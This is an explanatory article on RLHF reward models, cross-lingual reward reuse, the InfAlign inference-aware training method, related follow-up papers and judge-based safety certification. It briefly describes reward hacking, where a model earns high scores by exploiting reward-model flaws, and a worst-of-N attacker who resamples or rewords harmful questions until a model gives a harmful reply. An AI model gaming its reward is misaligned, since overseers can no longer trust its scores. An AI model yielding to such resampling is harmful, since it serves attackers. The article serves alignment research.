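Chatbot developers use scores from a reward model to judge which of two harmless answers is better, because a safety classifier can only flag harmful ones. Balashankar has worked on reusing one reward model across languages and, in InfAlign, on training a language model to suit the way its answers will later be selected.

### Rewards, penalties and win rates

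To build a reward model, developers usually ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. They then train the model so that the difference between its scores for the two answers, r(y) and r(z), predicts the choice:

chance that people prefer y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance.

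Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if the two are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible trained model follows a simple rule, in which ∝ means "in proportion to":

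new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and one has a reward 1 point higher. After training with β = 1, the model gives the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.5, the ratio is 7.4.

The penalty helps the model keep its existing abilities. It also limits reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

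Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any further training. The system draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, which takes about N times as much computation per reply. With either method, developers usually report how often a judge prefers the new system's answer to the starting model's. This is called the win rate, and 50% means no improvement.

### Borrowing a reward model from another language

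Human preference data is expensive to collect, and most languages have little of it. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained on preferences in one language could align a model that writes in another. They expected this to work if the underlying model understood both languages and a good answer in one was still good in the other.

They tested summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. For summaries they tried both RLHF and best-of-N, but for dialogue they relied on best-of-N because reinforcement learning didn't work well on that dataset. PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 judged the answers, and people judged a smaller sample. In the best cases, people preferred the aligned model's answer more than 70% of the time. The two language models agreed with people on 59% to 69% of comparisons, about as often as people agree with each other on such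 tasks.

For summarization with best-of-N, the borrowed reward models produced an average win rate of 58.8% across 30 language pairs, compared with 57.5% for reward models trained on machine-translated preferences. The difference is small, but borrowing also takes fewer resources because one reward model can serve every language.

A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the language the model was writing in. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to favour certain words in its own language, which a model writing in that language then learns to overuse. A model writing in another language would rarely produce those words. Their evidence for this is weak. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in reward scores when a reward model scored text in its own language, and 63% when it scored text in another.

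The reward models weren't very accurate either. Some of the dialogue models predicted people's choices less well than a rule based only on length, yet they still improved the answers. The authors studied only languages with plenty of text, and they caution that the method may work less well where cultures differ on what makes a good answer.

### Why the best single answer can be the wrong goal

RLHF rewards a model as if it will answer each prompt once, but many systems draw several answers and choose among them. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to train models for such systems. Balashankar and Ziteng Sun contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

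Inference is the use of a model after training, and an inference procedure is the method that produces the final answer. Besides best-of-N, Balashankar and his co-authors study worst-of-N, which keeps the lowest-scoring of N answers. It represents an attacker who asks a harmful question N times and uses the most harmful reply.

The paper scores each answer by its calibrated reward, which is the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that the answer beats, counting ties as half. A model's average calibrated reward is therefore its win rate against the starting model when each gives one answer.

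Suppose model A always gives answers with a calibrated reward of 0.6. Model B gives an excellent answer (0.95) 30% of the time and a poor one (0.4) the other 70%. The win rates below compare each model with the starting model, using the same procedure for both and ignoring the KL penalty.

| | Single answer | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| Model B | 56.5% | 63% | 87% |

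Ordinary training would choose A, which is much worse than B under best-of-4. A's four answers are all equally good, so it gains nothing from the extra draws, while the starting model's best answer improves. A wins only if it beats all four of the starting model's answers, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%. B has a 76% chance of giving at least one excellent answer in four tries, and an excellent answer beats all four of the starting model's answers 81% of the time. Under worst-of-4, A is better because it never gives a poor answer.

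### The right reward exists but is hard to find

Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any inference procedure, ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward produces the model that maximizes win rate under that procedure minus the usual KL penalty.

The proof is short. Call the best model π* and the starting model π₀, and give each answer y the reward

R(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π₀(y))

Under the RLHF rule above, training multiplies each old probability by e^(R/β), which equals π*(y) / π₀(y), so the result is exactly π*. But nobody can calculate this reward without already knowing π*, so the proof shows only that a suitable reward exists.

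According to a second theorem, the right reward for an answer is the rate at which the win rate rises as the model gives that answer more often, measured at the best model, π*. This is circular because the best model in turn depends on the reward. A developer could alternate between updating the reward and the model, but each reward update would involve a sum over every possible answer. The researchers also couldn't show that the process would end at the best model.

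### Calibrate, transform, train

Their practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, has three steps. The first is to calibrate the reward. For each training prompt, the developers draw 100 answers from the starting model and score them. If a new answer beats 80 of them and ties with 4, its calibrated reward is 0.82. Only the order of the scores matters, so the reward model can score one prompt's answers higher than another's without affecting the result.

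The second step transforms the calibrated reward to suit the inference procedure. For best-of-N and worst-of-N, the probability that y is the final answer is

best-of-N: N × π(y) × C(y)^(N−1)

worst-of-N: N × π(y) × (1 − C(y))^(N−1)

Here π(y) is the model's usual probability of giving answer y, and C(y) is the calibrated reward of y, measured against the same model's answers. With N = 4, best-of-N makes an answer with C(y) = 0.9 about 2.9 times as likely as usual, and an answer with C(y) = 0.5 half as likely.

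Both procedures depend only on how answers rank. In theory, the calibrated rewards of any starting model's answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a transformation that works well for one starting model should work well for all. The authors could therefore search for good transformations on a toy model whose answers were numbers between 0 and 1. They solved the circular equations for this model and found that simple exponential functions of the calibrated reward, u, did almost as well as the exact solutions.

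| Procedure | Transformed reward |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-2 | e^(5u) |
| Best-of-4 | e^(10u) |
| Worst-of-2 | −e^(−5u) |
| Worst-of-4 | −e^(−10u) |

Under e^(10u), improving an answer from 0.9 to 1 adds about 148 times as much reward as improving one from 0.4 to 0.5. Training therefore favours a model that occasionally gives excellent answers. In the earlier example, the average transformed reward is about 403 for model A and 4,046 for model B, so training would now favour B. The negative versions penalise the worst answers most and would favour A.

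The third step is ordinary RLHF with the transformed reward. Since only the reward changes, developers can keep their existing training software.

### Results on three tasks

The team tested the method on two sets of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. Both the language model and the reward model were versions of Google's PaLM 2 S. The judge was the larger PaLM 2 M, trained on the same kinds of human preferences.

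The baselines were RLHF with the original reward and three methods designed to do well on single answers, called IPO, BOND and BonBon. The team trained each with several penalty strengths and compared win rates at similar distances from the starting model.

With best-of-4, InfAlign-CTRL's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. With worst-of-4, it was up to 5% higher on harmlessness. The "3–8%" in the abstract comes from these figures, which are the largest gaps found, so a typical gain would be smaller.

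The team also tried best-of-2 and best-of-32 on helpfulness. As the toy model had predicted, e^(5u) was better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4. Both beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32. The gains on helpfulness and summaries were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4.

Calibration helped even without a transformation. On single answers, the method did better than the baselines for helpfulness and harmlessness and about the same for summaries. One reason may be that calibration reduces reward hacking. To test this, the authors added "Sure" to the start of every preferred answer in the helpfulness training data and a refusal to those in the harmlessness data. They then tested the reward models on data where the worse answers had these phrases instead. The calibrated models stayed more accurate, which suggests they relied less on the phrases.

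### Limits of the method

The even spread of calibrated rewards, and the formulas based on it, assume that a model's outputs are continuous, so that no two answers tie. Real models produce text from a finite vocabulary, but the assumption does little harm for long replies, because any exact wording is very unlikely. It fails for a yes-or-no question, where four draws may all give the same word. The proof that a suitable reward exists doesn't need this assumption.

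Developers also have to know the inference procedure in advance. The results for different values of N suggest that a wrong guess about N does little damage, but a wrong guess about the type of procedure could be serious. A model trained for best-of-N can do well even if many of its answers are poor, and an attacker using worst-of-N would look for those poor answers. Worst-of-N simplifies real attacks, because a real attacker can also reword the question after each refusal.

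Calibration took about 29% of the total training time. Drawing 100 answers per prompt takes 100 passes through the model. The authors count each round of training as three passes, so 80 rounds take 240, and calibration accounts for 100 of the 340 total passes. With only 20 rounds, its share would be more than 60%.

Using fewer answers would save time but make the calibrated rewards less accurate, and the exponential magnifies errors. With 100 sampled answers, the estimate for an answer whose true calibrated reward is 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03, and an error of that size changes e^(10u) by about a third.

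### Later work on inference-aware methods

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) describe their objective in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* as a generalisation of InfAlign. They point out that InfAlign-CTRL handles only win rates, procedures similar to best-of-N, and one reward at a time. The method needs calibrated rewards to be evenly distributed, a condition that fails when developers combine several correlated rewards.

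The aim is one model that can serve users with conflicting preferences. Suppose answers are numbers from 0 to 1, and one user wants 0 while another wants 1. Training on the average of their rewards produces a model that always answers 0.5, which suits neither. If each user will choose the better of two answers, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. If each user has more answers to choose from, the best model concentrates them near 0 and 1.

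Takakura and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the transformed reward throughout training, using eight answers from the current model for each prompt. This is close to the alternating process that Balashankar and colleagues had thought impractical, but it uses a small sample instead of summing over every answer. Takakura and colleagues also prove that, for best-of-N, the process approaches the best model if each update is accurate enough. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method produced better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than standard training when both used best-of-4, but it did no better on single answers.

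*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026) addresses the same mismatch for people who can't retrain the model. Its method chooses the prompt's instructions and how many answers to generate together.

In one of their examples, the first prompt gets one question right 40% of the time and another 90% of the time, while the second prompt gets each right 62% of the time. The first prompt is better for single answers, averaging 65%. But majority voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong and raises it on those it usually gets right, so with a vote over ten answers, the first prompt's success rate falls to 63% and the second's rises to 77%.

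Across six tasks, choosing the prompt and the number of answers together did up to 50% better than choosing only the prompt. Mahmud and colleagues don't cite InfAlign, so their work suggests that the problem matters, but it is weaker evidence that Balashankar's solution has spread.

### Grading with an imperfect judge

Most of these results depend on one model grading another. InfAlign's judge matched human preferences only about 77% of the time, and testing on more prompts wouldn't remove a judge's systematic errors. The 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues, on which Balashankar advised, deals with a simpler version of this problem, in which each answer either passes or fails.

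For the judge described earlier, a 25% limit on failures became a 30% limit on flags. Suppose the developers estimated its error rates from 100 human-labelled answers, 20 of them bad, and the judge then grades 10,000 more. The test lowers the limit on flags from 30% to about 25% to keep the risk of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%. Almost 98% of the uncertainty behind this reduction comes from the 100 human labels, so having the judge grade more answers would barely help.

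The authors also work out when the judge is worth using at all, compared with a test based only on the human labels. For large samples, it helps if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR) / R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

TPR is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, FPR is the share of good answers it flags, α is the limit on failures and R is the model's true failure rate. With the judge above, the left side is (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.64. If the model fails 20% of the time, the right side is 0.57 and using the judge improves the test. If it fails 15% of the time, the right side is 0.76 and the human labels alone give a better test.

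Feng and colleagues checked the theory on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety. A rival approach, prediction-powered inference, was usually better at certifying models that were safe. Feng and colleagues accept this because their test shows how good the judge is, which helps developers choose one. According to the abstract, the method controls false certification for finite samples, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. The authors warn that the approximation may fail when there are very few human labels or when failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing.
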